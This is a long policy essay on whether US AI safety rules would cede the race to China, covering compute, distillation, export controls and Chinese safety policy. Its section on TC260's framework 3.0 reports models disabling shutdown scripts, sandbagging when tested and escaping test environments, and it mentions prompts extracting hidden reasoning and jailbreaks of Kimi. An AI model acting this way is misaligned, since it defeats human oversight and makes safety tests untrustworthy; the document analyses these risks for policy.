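Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one, somewhat less than the ten to one that Alexander assumed in 2025.

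Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share even lower, at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips and the computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. The true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

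If 660,000 is a third of China's total, the country had the equivalent of about two million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million in 2025 and used roughly half of that capacity for research and training. In China, several frontier developers and everyone else who uses AI have to share the two million.

### How much Chinese progress depends on American progress

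Chinese companies are closer behind than one might expect with so much less compute. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho examines three ways a company could make up for having a tenth of its rivals' compute: inventing better methods, copying other people's, and distillation.

He doubts that developers with less compute have an advantage in invention. DeepSeek has devised clever ways of saving compute, and scarcity gives its researchers a reason to take risks on unusual ideas. But testing ideas takes a lot of compute, and the largest advances have mostly come from OpenAI and Google.

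AI developers can copy each other's methods quickly. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several companies produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. But American companies can copy Chinese methods just as easily, especially from open models. A company that copies a method also still needs perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leader keeps improving during that time.

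Distillation helps followers the most. Ho tentatively guesses that it can cut the compute needed for a given ability severalfold, but not tenfold. It also needs little data. Engineers can distil DeepSeek's R1 with about four billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

A distilled copy is less capable than the original, though. On a difficult science test, R1 scored 71.5%, a version distilled into a model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Reasoning well across many kinds of task probably also requires large-scale training by trial and error, which the follower has to do itself.

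On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They alleged, for example, that Z.ai had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus to collect billions of tokens by mid-2026.

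The agencies described fake accounts, resellers who hid where requests came from, and prompts that tricked a model into revealing its hidden reasoning. They also said DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training left out the cost of data it had obtained this way. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them.

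China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*. Distillation is common, as the ministry says, but that doesn't answer the allegation about fake accounts. Anthropic had made a similar allegation in February, when it said three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, Just Security reports.

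Distillation clearly happens, but it is less certain that it is the core of Chinese development. The accusers have commercial or political reasons to think so, and Ho's estimates suggest that distillation helps a lot but makes up for only part of the compute gap. The White House took a more modest view in April. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that distilled models don't match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

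### Six months at half speed

If American laboratories worked at half speed for six months, they would make three months of normal progress. If Chinese companies' progress didn't depend at all on American work, they would make the full six months of progress and gain three months on the Americans.

Let d be the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress. That share also runs at half speed, so Chinese companies make 6 − 3d months of progress. The American lead therefore shrinks by 3 × (1 − d) months.

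| | d = 0 | d = 1/3 | d = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months by which the lead shrinks | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| What remains of a four-month lead | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| What remains of an eight-month lead | 5 | 6 | 8 |

After six months at half speed, American developers would still be a month ahead, even if they started with the smallest lead and Chinese developers did not depend on them at all. A second six months at half speed would put the Americans behind in that case, but not if they started eight months ahead.

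Nobody has measured d. It is probably above zero, because Chinese companies apparently go to great trouble to access American models, and probably below one, because DeepSeek invents methods of its own.

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. Most measured lags are shorter than that. Borrowing from American companies could explain much of the difference, but so could good Chinese engineering or benchmarks that overstate how capable Chinese models are. Even if borrowing explains the size of the gap, we still wouldn't know how much Chinese progress would slow if American progress did.

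The formula also assumes that an American slowdown affects Chinese companies immediately, but a company seven months behind can keep learning from American models that already exist. Even if Chinese companies followed exactly seven months behind (d = 1), the lead would fall from seven months to four by the end of the slowdown. It would recover over the next seven months, as Chinese companies reached the stretch where American work had been slow. A government that expected a crisis while the lead was reduced might not be reassured by the later recovery.

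How much a slowdown would shrink the American lead also depends heavily on what the American companies slow down. If they do less research but keep selling access to their newest models, Chinese companies can keep distilling those models. Continuing research at full speed while keeping the strongest models in-house or limiting them to selected customers may slow Chinese progress without slowing American progress. A slowdown that also delays releases would therefore probably shrink the lead less than one that affects research alone.

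### What safety rules cost

The safety rules in the American bills that Alexander reviewed would have a much smaller effect. He estimated that they would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model. If a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years, and each doubling adds the same amount of time, losing 2% of its compute would set the United States back about three to six days. Even a 10% increase in training costs would set it back only two to four weeks.

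He thinks rules on the use of AI could do more harm, because he expects China to compete mainly by putting slightly worse models into factories, robots and weapons. His example is a 2024 Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it every year for discrimination. Small organisations may give up on AI rather than carry out these assessments, an effect that safety rules for a few giant developers don't have.

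AI safety rules might help America's position. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and a rule that let governments track where chips are would make smuggling harder. Alexander concludes that nobody can yet tell whether such rules would slow America or speed it up relative to China.

A critic could accept all of Alexander's figures and still object that money is the wrong measure. His 1% includes only a rough allowance for delay. If a company had to wait two months for permission before each large training run, it could lose two months every time while spending almost nothing on compliance, a serious loss against a lead of four to eight months. Rules also tend to grow, and several small delays could add up to a large one.

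This is a good argument against licensing, or any rule that makes companies wait a long time for approval. It is much weaker against the rules Alexander describes, which don't make a company wait for permission. If a company has to delay only the release of a model, it can continue its research in the meantime, while its rivals have to wait longer to distil the model.

### What a long pause costs

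A long unilateral pause, by contrast, could eliminate the American lead. If American companies stopped all frontier development for a year, the lead would shrink by 12 × (1 − d) months. An eight-month lead would become a four-month deficit if d is zero, while China would draw level at the end of the year if d is a third.

These figures probably exaggerate how far ahead China would get, because once Chinese companies matched the best American model, they would have nothing better to distil. They would then have to do the expensive experiments themselves, with about a seventh of America's compute. Catching up during a pause would therefore be much easier for them than pulling ahead once they had caught up. But a pause of several years would give them time to do both, and no plausible value of d eliminates that risk.

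### Export controls and Chinese chips

Export controls already slow China down, so how fast it can develop AI depends partly on decisions in Washington. This complicates the usual assumption behind the objection, that China would proceed at full speed while America held back.

Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute America and China would each add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if it sold China its better chips.

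If a fall from ten to two lasted, it would equal roughly eight to 17 months by his conversion of compute into time, far more than six months at half speed. Stopping all smuggling might gain six to 12 months. These estimates are crude, and a change in new purchases takes years to alter the total stock. Even so, a government worried about losing its lead could make up for a moderate slowdown by enforcing its own export rules.

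Washington has not consistently kept advanced chips from China. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia was preparing in April 2026 to export its H200 chip there. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Opponents of export controls reply that a chip shortage pushes China to make its own chips and to use the ones it has more efficiently. Alexander thinks China would try to do both no matter what America sold it. The controls also make it harder to ask Beijing to cooperate on safety.

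Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips. Epoch AI finds that Huawei has become the main source of new AI compute in China, at least on paper and excluding smuggled chips, now that American rules have interrupted Nvidia's legal sales. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will still prefer Western chips for some years, because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and badly documented, but accepts that they could train on Chinese chips at a higher cost.

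The greater difficulty is quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. AI chips need a type of fast memory that China can't yet make in large amounts. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, giving it about 100 times as much compute overall. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

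Huawei hopes to overcome the weakness of its individual chips by stacking their circuits vertically, but the first AI chip made that way isn't due until 2030. Alexander expects China to solve its chip shortage sometime in the 2030s, and he accepts that the objection would then be relevant to rules strict enough to slow America substantially. Anyone who expects superintelligence before then, and fears that China will build it first, has to explain where the chips would come from. Apart from Huawei's limited output, the most likely sources are American sales, smuggling and rented data centres abroad, and the United States has at least some control over all three.

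## What Chinese leaders and official documents say about the danger

Chinese officials have spoken publicly about AI escaping human control since at least 2023, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping did so himself. But they often call for faster AI development in the same speech or document, so people who want a treaty and people who think one is hopeless can both quote them.

### What the leaders said

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the official English translation, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he said that with AI advancing so fast, "we must" keep improving measures to "forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control".

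This was Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by China specialists. At a Politburo study session in January, he had raised the danger of losing control of future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group adds that Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks or mention it only as a formality. Xi made it the second of his four main points.

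His first point was that countries should seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to develop AI and share it openly. He did not explain how AI might get out of control or what would happen if it did, and he did not ask anyone to slow down. Right after the sentence about human control, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a complaint about American export controls.

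Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior officials, criticised the race itself at Davos in January 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to superintelligence, quotes him in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (MIRI, 2026). Ding said that if countries continued their "reckless competition", the result would be a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. He offered to help write rules through the United Nations, so that AI would become "Ali Baba's treasure cave" rather than Pandora's box. Of all these officials, Ding comes closest to describing an assurance game, because he blames the danger on countries racing each other. But in the passage MIRI quotes, he doesn't specify the harm, so he could mean anything from a trade war to extinction.

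Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, had different worries. On 13 September 2026 he published a magazine article listing six risks from AI, which Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* summarises:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and threaten China's political system.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier.
3. Spies and careless users cause large leaks of data.
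4. Countries with a technological lead use it to hold others back.
5. AI disrupts the way the state governs society.
6. AI transforms warfare.

None of the six headings is about AI escaping human control. According to the extracts in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new phase of hacking, and worried that they endangered China's critical infrastructure. An intelligence minister can be expected to write about enemies and spies, but a government that thinks of AI mainly as a weapon that others hold has a reason to build its own. Chen also called for more research into chips and other core technologies.

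Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, used the strongest language, though he had the least authority. In July 2023 he told the Security Council that the world must stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse", and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", as MIRI quotes him. Zhang was asking for the ability to stop an AI system. A government could have that ability and still build more capable systems as fast as possible, so his request falls short of what Western campaigners want, though it sounds similar. Three years later, Xi also compared AI to a horse, promising that China's "fine steed of AI" would gallop "with both speed and stability".

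### TC260's three frameworks

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, has described the danger in much more detail. It published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has updated it every September since, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful internet regulator.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in version 1.0 the committee could not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. The committee was partly addressing foreigners. One of its aims in the English text was to promote consensus among governments and international organisations, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which reproduces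 that text for European standards bodies.

In version 2.0, in September 2025, TC260 added that the crisis might begin with a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence. It also made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. According to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, its proposed measures included keeping final decisions in human hands and building "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website said the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including "AI breaking loose". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, thought that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into Chinese policy.

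By September 2026, TC260 was warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to make better AI, which then speeds up the next round. In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee says this acceleration has already begun to show and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

It also added deception to its list of risks. A model may break rules to complete a task, take permissions and resources that nobody gave it, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 cites three kinds of behaviour from industry reports:

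- **Resisting shutdown.** After users told them to stop, some models carried on with their tasks by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script.
- **Hiding ability.** Some models noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or covered up what they had done, to get a better assessment.
- **Breaking out.** Some models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores.

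The committee doesn't name a developer, but its last description closely matches the attack by OpenAI's agents in July. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety tests less reliable.

The best evidence in the official texts for the reply to "but China" is how the committee that writes China's AI safety guidance changed that guidance over two years. It first described loss of control as hypothetical, then listed early cases after researchers and companies had reported them. It also began studying what rules countries could agree on for "catastrophic risks". So evidence of danger reaches people who advise the Chinese government, and they change what they write.

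But the same framework calls promoting innovation the "first priority" of AI governance. It also lists American policy as a risk to AI safety, because "certain countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. A Chinese official who promises to reduce AI safety risks may therefore partly mean that Washington should sell China more chips.

### What legal force a framework has

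A company can ignore the framework without breaking the law. Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, compare it to the voluntary AI risk framework of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology. They expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster.

The process has been quick so far. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the technical standards needed to put it into practice. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and the yearly frameworks let it keep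 its influence without them.

Labeling AI-generated content is a convenient first step for China's government, because the Communist Party already wanted to control what people see online. Rules about shutdown and self-replication may take longer, although Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents.

### Safety, security and control

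The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so a Chinese speaker does not have to choose between them. In English, AI safety usually means preventing a system from doing harm by itself, while AI security means protecting systems and countries from attackers. The word appears twice on the cover of framework 3.0, and the official English translates it as "Safety" in the document's title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name.

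Translators decide whether to write "security" or "safety". In the official English version of his speech, Xi asked how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions. A bilingual version edited by the newsletter Sinocism, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), uses "safety" in the same question. The first version alone might make an American reader think of hackers, and the second alone might suggest rogue AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) avoids the choice by writing "safe/secure".

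The party's newspaper often uses *anquan* (safety or security) in its broadest sense. People's Daily's *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026) calls AI a key variable in national security, which in China includes the security of the party's rule. So a speech about AI *anquan* could be about extinction, foreign spies or banned political content.

"Control" is similarly ambiguous. Arcesati points out in the DigiChina forum that when Chinese officials call AI "controllable" (*kekong*), they may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (*shikong*), which Xi used in Shanghai, is narrower, and she thinks it probably refers to AI systems running amok. But she doubts that China's leaders worry about alignment, making an AI's goals match its makers' intentions, in the way Western safety researchers do. The day before Xi spoke, an essay in the party's leading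 theoretical journal gave human control a wider meaning that included preserving people's own judgement and power.

Xi said that the world should take the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI seriously, and TC260 uses the same two terms as headings in framework 3.0. The framework lists deception and resistance to shutdown among the inherent risks, and AI escaping human control among the secondary risks. If Xi was using the terms as the committee does, he had at least been given a speech that covered the dangers Western researchers worry about.

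The best way to resolve the ambiguity is to look at the specific problem a text describes rather than the general word it uses. A text about a model disabling its own shutdown script concerns loss of control, not censorship, whether *anquan* is translated as "safety" or "security". By that test, TC260 is clearly writing about loss of control, Xi probably was, and Chen mostly wasn't.

Sheehan and Singer find that the wish to control politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change. But they note that an AI that escaped human control would escape the party's control too. A government that wants to stay in power might take that danger more seriously than most, even if it cared little about the rest of humanity.

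### How large officials think the danger is

None of these texts gives a probability of catastrophe. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published by CNA, suggests that Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable, and expect standards, regulation and state oversight to contain its risks. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

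According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a large think tank with ties to the Chinese state accepted that artificial general intelligence could escape human control. It made this risk a medium-to-low priority because it thought such an outcome was unlikely in the near term.

That ranking matters more than whether officials mention the danger. In the worked example of a race, Beijing is tempted to build superintelligence alone as long as it puts the risk of catastrophe below about 9%. A government could believe the risk is 3%, write circuit breakers into its standards and still race. Confidence that the state can manage the problem also makes racing more tempting, because it lowers the estimate. Changing Beijing's choice would probably require persuading it that its own safeguards won't work, which is harder than persuading it that AI is dangerous.

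### MIRI's promising signals

MIRI says its memo shows that Chinese officials and prominent figures want to coordinate on AI. The memo is useful evidence against the claim that Beijing has never considered losing control of AI or refuses to discuss it. Chinese officials from a technical committee up to the president have raised the subject, and several have asked for international rules.

The version of MIRI's list updated on 13 October 2026 has 13 entries. Eight are about officials, government bodies or agreements between governments, and five are about scholars and a safety institute that some of them help to lead. All five scholarly entries mention extinction, existential risk or some other threat to humanity's survival, but none of the official entries does in the words that MIRI quotes. A reader skimming the list could easily mistake the scholars' views for the government's.

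MIRI also leaves out much of the context for its quotations. It quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but stops just before his complaint about "overstretching" national security. It quotes TC260 on recursive self-improvement without mentioning that innovation is the first priority, and it omits Chen's article, published a month earlier. It doesn't mention how Chinese state media and the foreign ministry reacted in September when the heads of American AI companies asked for a slower pace. China Daily called their appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the ministry complained of "fearmongering".

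MIRI seems to have noticed that it had overstated one point. In July it wrote that Xi had "warned that AI could escape human control", but by October it had removed that description and kept his own words. MIRI's selection of statements doesn't always favour its case. It left out TC260's references to catastrophic risks and human survival, which would have been stronger evidence than several of the statements it included.

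The larger problem is that officials can support global governance of AI without supporting restraint. Xi's proposals in Shanghai included training places for developing countries, a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai, and weather-warning systems for 30 countries. These would give China more influence without requiring any Chinese laboratory to slow down. None of the officials MIRI quotes offers to delay or forgo a more capable model.

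### Why cheap statements are weak evidence

A statement is good evidence that a government is willing to stop only if a willing government would be much more likely to make it than an unwilling one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing would accept an enforceable halt. Suppose also that a willing government would have a 90% chance of giving a speech about controlling AI. An unwilling one might still have a 70% chance of giving it, because the speech would impress foreign governments and require no concessions. Hearing the speech should then raise the observer's estimate only from 30% to about 36%.

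A decision to delay a strong Chinese model on safety grounds, at a real sacrifice, would be stronger evidence. If a willing government would do this half the time and an unwilling one only 5% of the time, the same observer should go from 30% to 81% confidence that the government is willing. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two kinds of evidence doesn't depend much on the exact values.

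Adding up many statements doesn't solve the problem, because officials copy each other. If the eight official entries in MIRI's memo were independent, and each was as informative as that speech, together they would raise the estimate to 76%. But if they mostly repeat one agreed position, they tell us little more than a single speech would.

Beijing also has reasons to talk about safety whether or not it plans to act. Lu argues in the DigiChina forum that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders gain more from showing foreign audiences that China shares their concerns, and she leaves open whether the leaders will act. The frameworks can also serve this purpose. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, asked about American warnings that AI could kill everyone, pointed to version 3.0,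 which had come out the day before.

Even an explicit Chinese promise to hold back would prove little by itself. In the worked example, at a 20% risk of catastrophe, a country that races still does better if its rival holds back. So if Beijing had decided to race because it didn't trust Washington, it would still want Washington to believe its promise. Chinese officials have just as much reason to discount American statements. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and American companies went on building larger models.

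### Why the words may still matter

Others argue that these statements have consequences, because Chinese officials and companies treat their leaders' words as instructions. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended the Shanghai conference, says officials use careful language on stage to give guidance that companies will interpret and may benefit from following. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish.

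There is good evidence that official texts adopt Xi's wording. Two months after his speech, TC260 copied his sentence about monitoring, early warning and human control almost word for word into the principles of framework 3.0. It also set out to answer the four questions that opened his speech. In December, People's Daily's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) repeated his instruction to strengthen risk awareness and keep AI "safe and controllable". Some of the language may have reached Xi from lower-level bodies, since TC260 had made preventing loss of control a principle ten months before he spoke.

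The frameworks also appear to be more than a show for foreigners. Sheehan and Singer note that the CAC released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, a few days before the UN General Assembly, where Beijing promoted a different initiative. They conclude that its main readers are Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. Version 2.0 is also a long guide that tells Chinese engineers how models cheat in tests, which a regulator would hardly need if the only aim were to reassure Washington.

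The statements are therefore better evidence that Chinese leaders believe in the danger than that they are willing to stop. Officials can cite Xi's phrases to justify testing, monitoring and emergency plans, and to demand budgets for them. These measures may slow some releases. But none of the instructions cover what an official should do if tests show that a model is too dangerous to develop further and an American company is about to build it anyway. The closest guidance is the order of priorities in framework 3.0, which puts innovation first. A year earlier, Sheehan and Singer had similarly concluded that Beijing gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in both words and actions.

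## What the Chinese state and its companies do

China regulates AI companies more closely than the US federal government does, and it has kept their products off the market for months at a time. But most of its binding rules concern what a model tells the public, and none of them limits how capable a model may be.

### What the law requires

The main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company must register its model with the CAC, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public as a chatbot. According to ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, companies probably get a model through by training it to give answers that officials will accept and by filtering out forbidden keywords. Developers use much the same training to stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb. But a model that avoids politics may still disable its own shutdown script, and registration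 is not meant to prevent that.

The rules also don't apply to a model until a company offers it to the public as a service. Chinese legal scholars and staff from companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek wrote in *Science* that China regulates the providers of AI services but exempts research and the publication of open models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A company could therefore train a far more dangerous model than any that exists today before the service rules applied. The group thought China's approach helped innovation, but suggested more caution with frontier models.

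In October 2025 China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. Under Article 20, the state will support AI research, help provide data and compute, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen its monitoring of risks. Concordia AI points out that the article creates no new obligations for developers and doesn't directly address any specific danger.

The rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, do create obligations for services that offer continuous emotional interaction, such as AI companions. If a user seems suicidal, the provider must intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact. Users under 14 need a parent's consent, and nobody may offer a minor a virtual partner or family member. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) notes that regulators dropped a stricter draft requirement that a human take over in an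 emergency. The rules protect children and vulnerable adults but do not address AI escaping human control.

The Chinese policy that comes closest to addressing that danger is a document on AI agents that the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued in May 2026. According to a Reuters report carried by The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, it lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Loss of control here seems to mean an agent misbehaving during a task. A developer could improve its monitoring as the policy asks and still build more capable agents just as fast. The mandatory standard on agent safety that China is now drafting could be stricter.

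One recent measure does apply before anyone builds a model. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies told universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they go ahead. Certain high-risk projects also need a review by experts. A committee could in principle stop a dangerous training run, but a company's committee would have to overrule its own employer, and state-linked institutes were still planning the standards for assessing risk when the measures came out.

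### What companies do about severe risks

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu (now Z.ai), endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments. They promised to fund safety teams, test their models by attacking them, allow outside oversight and do research on frontier safety. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, asked them to report on their progress by March 2025. But the commitments have no binding enforcement (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025).

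Three Chinese companies had already signed similar commitments at an international summit in Seoul. The Seoul commitments put more emphasis on deciding in advance what level of risk would be unacceptable. By October 2025, none of the three had fulfilled them, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, though companies elsewhere had a patchy record too. DeepSeek was not among the Chinese companies that renewed their domestic commitments that year.

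The most explicit Chinese rule for stopping is in a framework that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, wrote with Concordia AI. The framework sets "red lines" for dangers such as biological weapons, deception and self-replication, and a developer should suspend the development or deployment of any model that crosses one. The laboratory reported that none of the recent frontier models it had assessed crossed a red line. In a crisis this would be the most important rule, but the researchers who wrote it don't run the companies that would have to follow it.

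The companies publish little about their safety tests. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results by launch day. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks.

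These figures measure disclosure, and companies may do more testing in private. The count also gives a minor model the same weight as a flagship, and SemiAnalysis offered no comparable figure for American companies. Still, an earlier count gave a similar result. Of the 13 frontier companies covered in Concordia AI's 2025 report on the state of AI safety in China, nine had published technical reports and three had included specific safety results, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (2025). None had published results on loss of control or on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

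*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on conversations at the Shanghai conference. Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, which mostly concern content. Several people there also blamed American export controls for leaving too little compute for safety tests. That may be partly true, but the argument also serves companies that want more chips.

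Official testers have found serious weaknesses in Chinese AI models. In November 2025 CAICT published tests of 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated two high risk and nine medium risk. Concordia AI reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT has since added frontier risks to its benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) shows that companies register for CAICT's assessments and that CAICT anonymises most of the results, so customers often can't tell which company did badly.

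Not all Western companies do better than Chinese ones on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest of nine companies, but France's Mistral last, and the institute calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". The industry's lowest scores were for existential safety, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Seven outside reviewers gave the grades, based largely on public documents. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, so their low marks may partly reflect secrecy. The institute, which Tegmark leads, has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk.

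Some Chinese companies became more careful during 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance created a safety department and Moonshot curbed the use of Kimi for hacking, according to the briefs in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reports that Moonshot also began a review after researchers got Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons. These steps affect how people can use a model but don't amount to giving one up.

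### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI also runs its own tests for its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, so the platform doesn't depend on what companies choose to publish. It gives each model a risk index for hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. The very capable GPT and Claude families score consistently low, so the index appears to count a model's safeguards as well as its abilities.

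The 2025 edition covered 15 developers from several countries. The LessWrong post *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that, over the previous year, the highest risk index any model had reached rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risk, 31% for hacking and 17% for chemical risk. These figures track the riskiest model so far, so they are weak evidence about a typical one. Hacking risk spiked early for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, then fell, which suggests that Chinese companies can improve their safeguards when they try.

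The 2026 results are more worrying. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in July. In August, it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise could come from changes to the tests.

Concordia AI has unusually good access because it belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety and hosts a safety forum at the government's flagship AI conference. These ties also give it reasons to present Chinese efforts favorably, and its newsletters tend to describe small steps as promising signals. Its reports of missing tests and stagnating safety are more believable because they go against its interest.

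### Racing to superintelligence or spreading AI

China's main AI policy, "AI Plus", promotes the use of AI in every industry. The government began promoting it in 2024 and turned it into a national plan in August 2025. The plan sets targets of more than 70% uptake for smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, neither of which requires superintelligence.

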